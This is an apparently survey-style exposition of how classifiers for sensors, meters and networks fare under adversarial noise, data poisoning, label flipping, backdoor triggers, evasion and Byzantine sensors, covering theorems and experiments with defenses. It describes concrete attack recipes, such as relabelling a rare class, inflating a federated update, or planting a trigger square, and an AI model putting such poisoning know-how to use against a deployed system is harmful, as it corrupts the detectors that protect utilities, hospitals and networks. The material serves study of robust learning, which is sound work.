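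If an efficient algorithm works for every distribution of inputs and reaches error ε under malicious noise, then an efficient algorithm exists for nasty noise at the same rate η, with an error of at most

1.01 · (ε(1 − η) + η).

When a nasty adversary erases examples, the remaining ones look like a sample from a different distribution, so an algorithm that works for every distribution still works. It errs on a share ε of the inputs that the remaining examples represent and, in the worst case, on all inputs like the erased share η. At η = 0.05, the formula converts the lowest error achievable under malicious noise, 5.3%, to 10.1%, close to the optimum of 10%.

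Without noise, a standard way to gain confidence in a classifier is to train several and keep the one with the fewest errors on held-out examples. But a nasty adversary has seen the training and held-out examples together, so the held-out examples no longer provide an independent test. For their proof, Blanc and colleagues found a more elaborate procedure that still raises the chance of success efficiently.

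The equivalence fails for algorithms that rely on one known distribution of inputs. Suppose that all combinations of binary features are equally likely, and that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist, as most of cryptography assumes. Then for any ratio r, however large, there is a class of rules and a noise rate η for which an efficient algorithm can reach high accuracy under malicious noise at rate η, but no efficient algorithm can reach even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r.

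The labels in this class look random to anyone without a secret key, and a small part of the inputs carries that key in an error-correcting code. A nasty adversary can corrupt enough examples to erase the part that carries the key, but a malicious adversary can only add false copies beside the genuine ones. When the same input appears with both labels, the learner can detect the adversary's involvement and ignore that piece of the code.

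No meter or network produces data like this, so the result does not show that a particular detector will fail. But it does mean that a proof for malicious noise under an assumed input distribution, such as a Gaussian, does not automatically apply to a breached database.

Tolerance of malicious noise can be reliably converted into tolerance of nasty noise for algorithms that ignore contradictory examples. Adding the same input twice, once with each label, does not change the output of such an algorithm. ERM qualifies if it breaks ties in a fixed way, since every rule is wrong about exactly one of the two copies. If such an algorithm tolerates malicious noise at rate η for some distribution, an efficient algorithm can achieve almost the same error under nasty noise at any rate below η/2. The factor of two arises because a malicious adversary needs two examples to imitate one nasty replacement,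 one to cancel the genuine record by contradicting it and another to insert the false one. Blanc and colleagues also proved, again assuming one-way functions exist, that the factor cannot be smaller.

### A separate budget for each class

A single noise rate does not show how much of a rare class an adversary can corrupt. *Resilient Linear Classification* (Park, Weimer and Lee, 2017) counts corrupted examples separately for each class in its model of attacks on cyber-physical systems, in which software reads or controls physical equipment. In the bounded feature attack, the adversary may replace the feature vectors of up to α⁺ positive and α⁻ negative training examples. As in nasty noise, the adversary knows the algorithm and all the data. The paper's example is an intruder in a hospital data centre who can read everything but alter only the records from devices with a certain security flaw.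 The attack also covers label flipping, because giving a positive example the features of a negative one has the same effect as changing the negative one's label.

They judged a training method by the larger of its two class error rates on the original training data, for the worst possible data set and attack. A value of 1 means the attack can make the classifier misclassify every example of one class. They assumed that some linear classifier separates the original data perfectly.

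By this measure, a single altered example is enough to defeat support vector machines and logistic regression. Both methods replace the count of errors with a convex loss, which makes the computation fast but penalizes an error more the further the example lies on the wrong side of the plane. Suppose 86 examples lie about one unit from the plane and the attacker moves one of them 1,000 units away, on the other class's side. Leaving it on the wrong side adds about 1,000 to the loss. Turning the plane around to classify it correctly adds at most about 2 for each of the other 85 examples, or 170 in total, so the method turns the plane around.

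ERM only counts errors, so distance gives the attacker no advantage. ERM fails if the attacker alters at least half of either class, or if the total number of altered examples is at least the size of the smaller class. Coma-Puig and Carmona's Spanish data contain 10,500 cases of loss. If an attacker altered 10,500 records without a loss until they looked just like losses, a classifier that never raises an alarm would make 10,500 errors, no more than one that catches every loss.

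To remedy this, Park and colleagues add a majority constraint, which admits only classifiers that correctly classify more than half of the training examples in each class. This rules out a classifier that never raises an alarm. The attacker now has to alter half of one class to defeat the method completely, and at that point every linear method they considered also fails. Altering fewer examples can still do serious damage. In the Spanish example, their bound still allows the classifier to miss about half of the losses. With 50 examples per class and 10 altered in each, it allows an error rate of 60% in the worse class.

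The methods were tested on a detector of irregular heartbeats, using heart recordings with 37 examples in the positive class and 49 in the negative. The table gives the higher of the two classes' error rates.

| Attack | Support vector machine | ERM | ERM with majority constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One example moved far away | 100% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 16 positive and 21 negative examples moved onto the other class | 100% | 100% | 59.5% |

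The larger attack altered 37 examples, which is the size of the smaller class and therefore the number at which ERM can fail. The majority constraint kept the error well below the theoretical maximum of 92% for this attack, but a detector that misses three-fifths of one class is of little medical use. The figures also come from the original training data, not from new patients. Park and colleagues used only a fifth of the available data because exactly minimising the number of errors is so slow.

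Capping extreme values before training is a simpler protection against a single distant example. Park and colleagues object that the valid range is often unknown and that an attacker might alter the data after the cap. The first objection is weaker for many sensors, because signal strengths have a known scale and a household's connection limits how much electricity it can draw in half an hour.

### When the adversary wants one particular mistake

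In targeted poisoning, the adversary knows which input it wants misclassified and corrupts the training data to cause that error. A thief with access to a detector's training data, for example, only needs the detector to pass the readings that the thief's own meter will send. The learner has no information about which input is the target, and the overall error rate may hardly change.

*Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) studied an adversary who can only add correctly labelled examples. In a location service whose users contribute fingerprints, such an adversary could submit accurate fingerprints but choose where to record them. Blum and colleagues measured the attackable rate, the probability that a random input is one the adversary could make the classifier misclassify.

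Their simplest example has a single feature between 0 and 1 and a detector that raises an alarm inside one interval. Suppose every value is in fact benign. One learner chooses the longest interval that contains no benign training example. With plenty of data, the gaps between examples are short, so the learner makes few errors. But an attacker who wants a certain value to cause a false alarm can add benign examples to all the other gaps until the one around the target is the longest. This works for any value that does not appear in the training data. A learner that chooses the shortest interval that fits the data raises no alarm here, whatever the attacker adds. Both learners fit the training data perfectly, so the attack works only because of how the first learner chooses among rules that fit equally well.

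Blum and colleagues proved that, for halfspaces with two or more features, no learner can guarantee a low attackable rate if inputs may lie arbitrarily close to the true plane. A guarantee is possible if there is a margin between the inputs and the plane, but the number of training examples needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For support vector machines, this exponential growth occurs even when the margin is large and the attacker may add only one example.

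These results are less discouraging if the attacker can add at most t examples. For any class of VC dimension d, about d·t/ε training examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and some classes need that many. With 48 readings (d = 49), t = 100 and ε = 0.05, this is about 98,000 examples, ignoring constants.

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, considered a stronger adversary, who can replace up to b of the m training examples with anything. They proved that any class that is learnable without an attack remains learnable if b/m shrinks towards zero as the data set grows. One of their methods trains on a random subset of √(m/b) examples. With a million examples, 100 of them replaced, the subset has 100 examples and at most a 1% chance of containing a replaced one. This method works only if the adversary cannot predict the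 random choice, and it leaves nearly all the data unused. Gao and colleagues also gave a method in which classifiers trained on separate parts of the data vote, which withstands an adversary who knows the random choices.

If the adversary can corrupt a fixed fraction of the data, however small, the guarantee fails even for halfspaces with three features. In Gao and colleagues' counterexample, malicious inputs lie on a horizontal circle above the origin, and an equal number of benign inputs lie on a matching circle below it. For a target on the upper circle, the adversary flips the labels on a short arc around it and on the diametrically opposite arc of the lower circle. A tilted plane through the origin then fits all the labels, so the data are indistinguishable from clean data labelled by that plane. Given enough data, a PAC learner must find such a rule, so it will misclassify the target.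 With a budget of 1%, the two arcs contain about 0.7% of the inputs, so the overall error stays low, but the adversary could do the same to almost any input it chose.

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) showed in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* that a learner can limit this damage if it does not aim to drive its error to zero. Such a learner ignores patterns as small as the two arcs, even real ones. If the class contains the true rule, the best achievable error under targeted poisoning is of order d·η, where d is the VC dimension and η is the noise rate. For a halfspace on 48 readings and a noise rate of 0.1%, that is about 4.9%, ignoring constants. ERM's overall error under ordinary nasty noise at the same rate is at most about 0.2%. If the best rule in the class has some error without an attack, targeted poisoning can at least double that error for any deterministic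 learner, in some cases even when there are only two candidate rules.

Gao and colleagues' experiments on real data also suggest that fitting the training data closely carries a risk. Across four kinds of classifier, from nearest neighbours to convolutional neural networks, methods with high ordinary accuracy could be more vulnerable to targeted poisoning. Two standard ways of preventing overfitting did not help.

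## When individual sensors or features are corrupted

A broken or hijacked sensor usually corrupts only some of the values in an example, leaving the label and the readings from other sensors correct. An adversary who controls a few features is weaker than one who replaces whole examples, but can sometimes do almost as much harm.

### Unreliable features in the training data

Attribute noise corrupts individual features of an example but leaves its label correct. *Learning K-DNF with Noise in the Attributes* (Shackelford and Volper, 1988) introduced it to learning theory for binary features. The learner receives the corrupted features and the true label, but must produce a rule that is accurate on the true features.

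If every feature flips independently with the same probability, the noise is fairly harmless. Shackelford and Volper showed that an algorithm that is given this probability can learn conjunctions, which are rules that raise an alarm only if all the features in a certain set are present. Goldman and Sloan (1991), in *The Difficulty of Random Attribute Noise*, showed that an algorithm can learn them without being given the probability, as long as it is below 1/2.

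Real sensors fail at different rates. Goldman and Sloan proved that when each feature has its own unknown noise rate, the noise is "nearly as harmful as malicious noise". If the rates may exceed 2ε, no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε, however much data it has. Cheraghchi, Grigorescu and colleagues (2020) explain in *List Learning with Attribute Noise* that two different situations can produce exactly the same data.

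Suppose a meter has one sensor for an opened cover and one for a magnet, and half of the inspected customers are thieves. In one scenario, a customer is a thief exactly when the cover is open, but the cover sensor is wrong 12% of the time. The magnet sensor is always right, but the presence of a magnet matches theft for only 88% of customers. In the other scenario, the magnet and the cover swap roles. In both, each sensor's readings disagree with the inspectors' labels 12% of the time, independently of the other sensor, so no one can tell from the records which scenario is real.

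The true states of the cover and the magnet differ in 12% of cases, and the correct label in those cases depends on which of the two worlds holds. Any rule gets each of these cases wrong in one of the worlds, so its error is at least 6% in at least one of them. With a noise rate of ν, the same argument gives an error of at least ν/2 in one of the worlds, which exceeds ε when ν > 2ε.

This matters to a utility that trains on records from worn-out sensors and then installs new ones. If the worn-out sensors stay in use, the classifier only has to predict labels from noisy readings. Cheraghchi and colleagues note that a label-noise model can describe that much easier task. Testing the sensors also helps, because efficient algorithms can learn conjunctions when the noise rates are known. In the example, a technician who found that the cover sensor was faulty would know which world was real.

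Without such a test, the learner can return several rules. In list learning, for every situation that could have produced the data, the list must contain at least one rule with an error of at most ε. In the example, the list would be "the cover is open" and "there is a magnet", and someone would need other evidence to choose between them.

Cheraghchi and colleagues found an efficient method for conjunctions of a few features, provided the true features are at least pairwise independent. All the features in the conjunction equal 1 in every positive example, so they remain independent among the positive examples after independent noise is added. The algorithm keeps features that are independent of one another among the positive examples and whose values depend on the label, then lists every small combination of them. The running time includes a factor of (k/(εγ))ᵏ for a conjunction of k features,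 where γ is the gap between the highest noise rate and 1/2. When ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.25, this factor is about 1.7 million for k = 3 and about 190 trillion for k = 6.

For majority votes over half of the features, and therefore for halfspaces in general, the list can need exponentially many rules, which makes it useless in practice. Less is known about attribute noise controlled by an adversary. Robert Sloan claimed a polynomial-time algorithm for it in 1988, but he withdrew the claim in *Corrigendum to Types of Noise in Data for Concept Learning* (1992) and left open whether such an algorithm exists.

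### Three limits on changes made in use

Now suppose the training data are clean and the adversary alters inputs to the trained classifier. No guarantee of robustness is possible without a limit on the alterations, since an adversary who can change everything can make a malicious input identical to a benign one. Three limits are common, and the same classifier's robustness can differ greatly depending on which is used.

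A halfspace classifier might add up ten sensor readings and raise an alarm if the total is above 5. If every reading is 1 on a malicious input, the total is 10.

| Limit on the adversary | Typical cause | Smallest change that stops the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded change to all features | Interference that shifts every reading a little | Lower each reading by 0.5, a distance of 1.58 in all |
| Arbitrary change to at most l features | Hijacked sensors | Change one reading from 1 to −4 |
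| Deletion of at most K features | Dead sensors or blocked signals | Set five readings to 0 |

One hijacked sensor is enough here only because its reading can go far below zero. If the software rejects readings below 0 or above 1, the hijacker has to control five sensors, the same number as for deletion.

Support vector machines have some protection against bounded changes to the data. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (Ginodi, 2010) cites a 2009 proof by Xu and colleagues that the usual penalty on large weights is equivalent to training against an adversary who moves the data points. However, the limit on that adversary applies to the total movement across the training set, so the average shift per example is small when the set is large.

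Deletion does the most harm when a classifier relies on a single feature. If one of the ten sensors has a weight of 5.5 and the others have weights of 0.5, the total on the malicious input is still 10, but losing that sensor reduces it to 4.5. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) designed a training method to prevent this reliance, assuming an adversary who can set as many as K features of each example to zero. In the location system of Shifat and colleagues, where 0 means "no signal", switching off an access point sets its feature to zero.

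The standard loss for a support vector machine is max(0, 1 − y·(w·x)), where w is the vector of weights and the label y is +1 or −1. The product y·wⱼ·xⱼ is the contribution of feature j to the correct answer, so the adversary deletes the K features with the largest contributions. If s is the sum of those contributions, the loss becomes

max(0, 1 − y·(w·x) + s).

Globerson and Roweis minimise the sum of these losses plus the usual penalty on large weights. Because s depends on which features contribute most, the method tends to spread the weight over many features. They turned the problem into a quadratic program solvable in polynomial time, but it has far more variables than ordinary training. With 1,000 examples and 48 features, it has roughly 48,000, compared with about 1,000 for a support vector machine.

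In a synthetic test with 20 features, one feature was much more informative than the rest. Deleting it from a growing share of the test inputs raised the error of a support vector machine, while the robust method's error stayed roughly constant.

This method lets the adversary delete different features from each example, which is too pessimistic for a dead sensor, whose readings are missing from every example. Deleting the same features from all examples is more realistic, but the worst case is harder to compute. Globerson and Roweis could solve this version only by trying every possible set of deleted features, and there are about 6.5 billion ways to choose 10 features from 48.

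Zeng and Shen's sparse halfspaces concentrate their weight on a few features, so an attacker gains more by corrupting any one of them than if the weight were spread across many.

### How many corrupted features a vote survives

Unlike spreading weight across features, voting protects against a hijacked sensor that can report any number, because it limits how much one feature can influence the result. In *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted*, Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues (2019) divide n features into groups of k, train a separate classifier on each group and let the n/k classifiers vote.

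Each corrupted feature affects only one classifier. In the worst case, that classifier moves its vote from the correct class to the strongest rival, which reduces the correct class's lead by 2. The result is therefore safe against l corrupted features if the lead on the unaltered input is more than 2l. If all the classifiers are right, the lead is n/k, so the vote survives as long as

l < n/(2k).

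Mesterharm and colleagues give the example of 900 features split into nine groups of 100, with one classifier per group. If all nine classifiers are right before any corruption, the vote stays correct with up to four corrupted features. If there are two classes and only seven classifiers are right, the correct class leads by five votes, and the vote stays correct with up to two corrupted features. Smaller groups make the vote tolerate more corruption, but each classifier then has less information and makes more mistakes. The method therefore needs data in which many groups can predict the class on their own.

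An operator can estimate the error under attack without simulating one, by counting the test examples on which the correct class leads by 2l votes or less. In one of Mesterharm and colleagues' experiments, 25 classifiers judged whether printed characters were italic. The error was around 6% without an attack, and this count gave an upper bound of 10% with five corrupted features. With 5,248 test examples, the bound must be raised by about 2 percentage points to hold with 99% confidence.

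Overlapping groups improve the tolerance only slightly. If a separate classifier were trained on each possible set of 100 features out of 900, more than half of the classifiers would avoid the corrupted features as long as at most five features were corrupted. With the nine separate groups, the limit is four. Mesterharm and colleagues proved that no other choice of 100-feature groups leaves a larger share of the classifiers uncorrupted in the worst case.

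They recommend shuffling the features before dividing them, so that the groups are equally informative. But if one sensor supplies many features, shuffling would spread them over many groups, and one hijacked sensor could then corrupt most of the votes. It is safer to put all the features from one device in the same group and measure l in devices rather than features. Voting doesn't protect the theft detectors of Li and colleagues, because all 48 readings come from the same meter.

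### A known list of alterations

Sometimes the operator can list the alterations an adversary might make, such as ten delay settings for a piece of malware. In *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs*, Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015) assume that the adversary can replace every input with one of at most m known versions of it. The learner trains on clean examples and tries to minimise its error on the worst version of each future input.

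The algorithm treats training as a repeated game. It creates every version of each training example, gives them all equal weight and finds the rule with the lowest weighted error. It then increases the weight of each version that this rule misclassified and trains again. After enough rounds, a classifier that picks one of the resulting rules at random for each input has an error within ε of the best that any mixture of rules in the class can achieve against this adversary.

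The method can use any existing ERM program, but the number of training examples needed for the guarantee grows with 1/ε⁴, instead of 1/ε² without an adversary. With 1,000 candidate rules, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this means about 1.8 million examples, ignoring constants, compared with 9,800 in the earlier calculation. With ten versions per example, the proof requires almost seven billion rounds of training. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

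Feige and colleagues also calculated the lowest error that any classifier could achieve. A benign input and a malicious one form a confusable pair if the adversary could turn both into the same altered input. If 100 inputs are equally likely and there are three such pairs that don't overlap, the adversary can make the two inputs in each pair look identical, so every classifier has an expected error of at least 3%. If there is no larger set of non-overlapping pairs, a classifier can achieve 3% by accepting errors on three inputs that together include at least one from every confusable pair.

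### Small shifts in every feature

When an adversary can shift every feature by any small amount, the possible alterations cannot be listed. Theorists instead measure a classifier's weakness by its boundary volume, the probability that a random input lies within distance r of an input that the classifier labels differently. The chance that an adversary who can move an input by up to r can cause an error is at most the ordinary error plus the boundary volume.

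For halfspaces on log-concave inputs, the boundary volume (the probability that an input lies within distance r of the decision boundary) is at most proportional to r, so small shifts rarely change the label. However, the best known methods for learning halfspaces with adversarial label noise output the sign of a fitted polynomial, not a halfspace. The boundary of such a classifier can pass so close to the data that a tiny shift changes the label of a large share of inputs.

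*Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) corrected this for log-concave inputs that have the same variance in every direction and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Its learner limits how often the polynomial's output changes when a random shift is added to the input. A final step classifies randomly shifted copies of each input and reverses the input's label if too many copies receive a different one. The error is at most opt + O(ε), and the boundary volume is at most proportional to r + ε.

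Robust agnostic learning needs almost no more examples or steps than ordinary agnostic learning. Both take about d^(1/ε²) of each, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. With d = 48 readings and ε = 0.3, that is about 5 × 10¹⁸ examples.

Lange and Vasilyan also describe a test for classifiers trained by an outside company. The customer can run it on the finished classifier to confirm that no shift of up to r changes its label for a given input, and does not have to trust the company. The test does not check the classifier's accuracy, and it relies on the standard assumption that any problem solvable quickly with random choices is also solvable quickly without them.

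### When people pay to change their features

In strategic classification, each change to a feature has a price instead of a fixed limit. Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters proposed the model in 2016. The operator announces a classifier f, and each person with true features x then presents the features z that maximise

(value of the decision f(z)) − (cost of changing x to z).

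The operator wants f to be right after everybody has made this choice.

For example, suppose that thieves would normally report less than 6 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day and honest customers 6 or more. Passing as normal is worth $1 a day to any customer, and each extra kWh reported adds 25 cents to the bill. If the detector flags reports below 6 kWh, a thief who would otherwise report 3 kWh can pay 75 cents to report 6 and pass. If the utility raises the threshold to 10 kWh, passing would cost every thief more than $1, so none would do it. The detector then separates the two groups perfectly, as long as honest customers who would normally report less than 10 kWh raise their reports to 10.

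That condition is a serious drawback. An honest household that normally uses 7 kWh a day would have to waste another 3 kWh to avoid an inspection. If it didn't know about the threshold and kept using 7 kWh, the detector would flag it. The model is better suited to loan applicants who know the lender's criteria than to electricity customers who don't know that a theft detector exists.

Hardt and his colleagues found an efficient, nearly optimal learner for separable costs. Such costs depend on how far a score of the presented features exceeds a score of the true ones, as in the electricity example. The best classifier is a threshold on the score of the presented features, so the learner only has to choose that threshold. For arbitrary costs, they proved that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard.

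### When dishonest sensors blind a network

In many sensor networks, each sensor decides for itself whether an event has happened and sends a one-bit report to a fusion centre, which combines the reports. Researchers call a sensor Byzantine if it sends false reports. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2013) calculates how many Byzantine sensors it takes to make the reports worthless.

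Let p be each sensor's detection rate and q its false-alarm rate. Given the true state, the sensors err independently. A fraction α of them are dishonest and always report the opposite of what they observe. The probability of a positive report is then

- with an event: (1 − α)·p + α·(1 − p)
- without an event: (1 − α)·q + α·(1 − q).

Subtracting the two gives (1 − 2α)·(p − q). For sensors that are right 90% of the time, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1. If all of them are honest, the chance of a positive report is 0.9 with an event and 0.1 without one. If a quarter are dishonest, the chances are 0.7 and 0.3. If half are dishonest, both are 0.5, so the reports are equally likely whether or not there is an event, and the fusion centre can only guess from how common such events are.

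The factor 1 − 2α also appears with random classification noise, where it has the same effect on the amount of data needed. By Hoeffding's inequality, a majority vote among 15 honest sensors of this quality is wrong less than 1% of the time. The same guarantee requires 58 sensors if a quarter are dishonest and about 1,440 if 45% are.

If more than half of the sensors always lied, the fusion centre could recover the truth by reversing the reports. To make the reports uninformative, a dishonest majority must therefore lie only some of the time, so that half of all reports are reversed on average. If 80% of the sensors are dishonest, each of them would reverse its observation with a probability of 62.5%.

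One half is the limit only if dishonest sensors know no more than honest ones. Some earlier studies assumed that they know the truth, which Kailkhura and colleagues consider unrealistic. But a burglar who has hijacked some of a building's motion sensors does know whether there is a burglary. If the dishonest sensors always report the opposite of the truth, the two probabilities become equal at

α = (p − q)/(1 + p − q).

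An attacker must corrupt 44% of the sensors to blind the network if each sensor is right 90% of the time, but only about 17% if each is right 60% of the time. A network of many cheap sensors can therefore be much easier to blind than the 50% figure suggests.

An attacker with too few sensors to blind the network may do better by falsifying only some reports. Kailkhura and colleagues considered an attacker who does not know how the fusion centre combines reports and so tries to make as many of them wrong as possible. If sensors are right 90% of the time and fewer than one in ten observations coincide with an event, most positive observations are false alarms. Reversing them would correct more errors than it caused, so the attacker should change negative reports to positive but leave positive reports unchanged.

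All these limits assume one-bit reports. Networks that average numerical measurements are more fragile, because adding 27 to two of 20 readings raises the average by 2.7. Kallas (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*, simulated a network of 20 sensors that reach a joint decision by exchanging measurements. False measurements from two of them made the network report a signal that was not there.

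### What robustness costs in accuracy

Most of these protections give up some accuracy on unaltered inputs, for instance by training on fewer features or moving a threshold. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification*, proved that some loss of accuracy is usually unavoidable for a single measurement and two classes. They describe an attack as a change in the measurement's distribution, such as a shift in its mean or spread. A classifier's sensitivity is the rate at which its accuracy changes with whichever of these parameters affects accuracy most.

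Their theorem states that, under mild conditions, the most accurate classifier is never the least sensitive one. Moving its decision boundary slightly in the right direction always reduces sensitivity but cannot increase accuracy.

The first reductions in sensitivity, however, lose little accuracy. In one of Al Makdah and colleagues' examples, the two classes are equally common and normally distributed, one with mean 0 and standard deviation 9, the other with mean 9 and standard deviation 4. The best single threshold is about 3.65, with an accuracy of 78.3%. Lowering it to 3 reduces the accuracy only to 78.2% but cuts the sensitivity by 11%, because accuracy barely changes near its maximum while sensitivity still changes at a steady rate.

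The trade-off comes from the overlap between the classes. If a gap separates them, the theorem's conditions fail, and a threshold in the middle of the gap is both perfectly accurate and insensitive to small changes. Al Makdah and colleagues conjecture that the trade-off also holds for more general classification problems, but their proof covers only the case of a single measurement.

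## Flipped labels in network and sensor training data

An attacker can put false labels in a training set by editing the stored labels or by misleading whoever assigns them. Editing requires a break-in or an insider. Misleading the labeller is often easier because many labels for sensor and network data depend on events outside the operator's control.

### Where labels come from

| Source | How it produces a label | How an outsider could make the label wrong |
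|---|---|---|
| Honeypot, a decoy device with no legitimate users | Everything sent to the decoy counts as malicious | Send it ordinary-looking traffic, so that similar traffic elsewhere raises alarms |
| Blocklist of malicious addresses | Traffic to or from a listed address counts as malicious | Move to an unlisted address, or get an innocent one listed |
| Inspection | A technician records what they find | Hide the meter bypass or bribe the technician |
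| Users | People confirm or dismiss alerts, or name an activity or place | Open an account and give false answers |
| Earlier model | The old classifier labels data for its successor | Evade the old classifier, whose mistake becomes a training label |
| Laboratory test | Researchers know which machines are attacking | Very little, without access to the laboratory |

Users have unusually direct control over the training labels in wearable activity recognition. The classifier learns to tell walking from sitting by motion-sensor readings, and often only the wearer knows which activity the readings represent. If one of 30 volunteers labels every activity falsely, about 3% of the labels are wrong. Because these errors all come from one person's movements, the classifier may fail far more often for people who move similarly than its average error suggests.

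An attacker can also change labels after they have been correctly assigned. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) points out that labels pass through annotation files, feature lists and the files that divide data into training and test sets. Anyone who can write to one of these files can flip a label without altering a recording. This includes insiders, intruders and dishonest annotation companies.

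### A rare class and an unchanged accuracy

Dahme tried this attack on a neural network that identifies vehicles by sound. The data consisted of about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne, of which 84.4% were of cars and 2.7% were of trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings, 0.5% of the total, as cars. Over three training runs, the network classified an average of 95.7% of the test trucks as cars. Its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as without the attack.

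The 48 flips affected about a quarter of the 182 trucks in the training data. If Dahme had picked 48 recordings at random from the whole collection, only one or two would have been trucks. The adversary in the earlier ε/2 counterexample had to flip a majority of the labels at each input, but here a quarter was enough, likely because some trucks sound like cars. Cars outnumber trucks by about 31 to one, so most of the correct labels among similar-sounding vehicles may already have been "car".

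Overall accuracy hides such a failure because it weights each class by its size. Suppose class k makes up a share βₖ of the test data and the classifier is right about a share aₖ of it. Then

accuracy = β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + … + βₙaₙ.

If an attack lowers the accuracy on one class r from aᵣ to aᵣ′ and changes nothing else, the total falls by

βᵣ · (aᵣ − aᵣ′) ≤ βᵣ.

A network that misses every truck therefore loses at most 2.7 percentage points of accuracy. Dahme states this bound for any classifier and any attack, but it covers only errors on the target class. Accuracy could fall further if the flips also made the network mistake buses for cars.

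Monitoring overall accuracy can reveal some attacks on rare classes if the test set is large enough, so Dahme goes too far in calling such attacks "provably invisible" to anyone who monitors only that measure. With 1,500 test recordings, chance alone can easily move the measured accuracy by a point, so a loss of 2.7 points might be mistaken for chance. With a million recordings, the same loss would be obvious. But if a class makes up only one example in 10,000, an attack on it lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.01 points, which few operators would notice.

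The unchanged accuracy of 87.6% is puzzling. If the clean network recognised nearly all trucks, misclassifying 95.7% of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points. Either the clean network already confused many trucks with vehicles other than cars, or the poisoned network did better on other classes. Dahme gives no breakdown by class that would settle this. A program that labels every vehicle "car" would score 84.4%, so even the clean network may have been poor at recognising small classes.

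Flipping more labels made little difference. The share of trucks classified as cars was 94.9% at a flip rate of 1% and 95.7% at 2%, although a 2% rate would mean flipping the labels of 192 trucks, more than the training data contained.

An operator who measured the error for each class would see the collapse immediately, provided the test labels were correct. If the attacker had flipped labels before the operator set aside the test data, some trucks in the test data would be labeled "car", and classifying them as cars would count as correct.

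### Random and chosen flips

In the vehicle experiment, the attacker chose the class but picked recordings within it at random. Papadopoulos, Thornewill von Essen and colleagues (2021), in *Launching Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems for IoT*, tested whether choosing individual records does more harm. They trained a linear support vector machine on 5% of Bot-IoT, a collection of 73 million traffic records from a simulated network. In one test they flipped labels at random, and in another they flipped the labels of the records closest to the classifier's decision boundary, which they expected to matter most.

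The chosen flips did less damage than random ones. With half of the labels flipped, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 61.0% under chosen flips and to 44.1% under random flips. Papadopoulos and colleagues concluded that an attacker should instead flip the labels of records far from the plane, though they did not test this. Their conclusion fits what Park and colleagues had found earlier, that a single distant example can turn a support vector machine's plane around.

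The figures are weak evidence for any more precise claim. Random flips at 50% erase all the information in two-class labels, so no training method could have done better than guessing. The training data contained only 370 benign records among 2.9 million. A program that always raised an alarm would have been right 99.99% of the time, and random flips at 5% would have created about 400 records mislabeled as benign for every truly benign one.

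The test labels were probably wrong as well. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, fell to about 61% in both tests. Almost every record in the collection is an attack, so a detector that still raised so many alarms could not have had such low precision if the test labels were correct. The scores therefore seem to reflect both damage to the classifier and errors in the test labels.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested evasion, using neural networks trained on clean data. The fast gradient sign method works out whether raising or lowering each feature would increase the network's loss, then moves every feature by the same amount s in the harmful direction:

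x′ = x + s · sign(∇ₓ loss).

The features were scaled to run from −1 to 1. With s = 1, half of that range, the accuracy of a two-class network fell from 99.6% to 76.8%, and that of a five-class network fell from 95.6% to 14.1%. Real malware could not make such changes freely, because the ten features include the minimum, mean and maximum duration of a group of records, and changing each one separately can produce a minimum above the mean.

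The type of classifier affects how much random label flips reduce accuracy. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared two linear models with a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. They trained each on 8,000 small images of handwritten digits or clothing and changed up to 20% of the labels to a random wrong class. The table gives the accuracy on clean test images.

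| Data and training labels | Random forest | Logistic regression | Linear support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, correct labels | 94.8% | 90.1% | 84.0% |
| Digits, 20% flipped | 94.0% | 83.0% | 79.1% |
| Clothing, correct labels | 84.6% | 83.0% | 76.7% |
| Clothing, 20% flipped | 84.4% | 78.0% | 70.7% |

A tree can isolate a few mislabelled examples, and different trees' mistakes partly cancel in the vote, whereas a linear model has only one plane per class to adjust. This may also help with meter readings or traffic, but Khan and Abusaqer used images and a single random seed. Their data's ten classes also make random flips easier to withstand. When 20% of labels are flipped, the correct label is about 36 times as common as any particular wrong one, compared with four times in a two-class detector.

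The forest lost its advantage against a backdoor attack, in which the attacker adds a fixed pattern, called a trigger, to some training examples and gives them a chosen label. The classifier learns to give that label to any input with the trigger. Khan and Abusaqer put a small white square on 5% of the digit images and labelled them "zero". The forest then classified all nonzero digits with the square as zeros, while its accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 94.8%.

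A trigger is unnecessary if flipped labels alone already make the network misclassify most of a class. When Dahme added a trigger to the 48 relabelled trucks, the network classified 94.9% of test trucks as cars whether or not they carried the trigger.

### When many devices train one model

In federated learning, the server usually combines the devices' updates by federated averaging. Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp (2025), in *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning*, give the formula. If client k has nₖ of the n training examples and returns parameters wₖ, the new model is

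w = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · wₖ.

Under the formula, if 100 clients have equal amounts of data and one trains on false labels, its deviation from the others makes up only 1% of the average in that round. An attacker can offset this by skipping the training and sending a made-up update with the deviation multiplied by 100. If the server trusts each client's own count of its examples, the attacker can also gain weight by exaggerating that count.

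Averaging also dilutes correct information about rare events. If only three of 100 homes have ever had an infected camera, and two of them label its traffic benign, those two homes are 2% of the clients but supply two-thirds of the labels for infected cameras.

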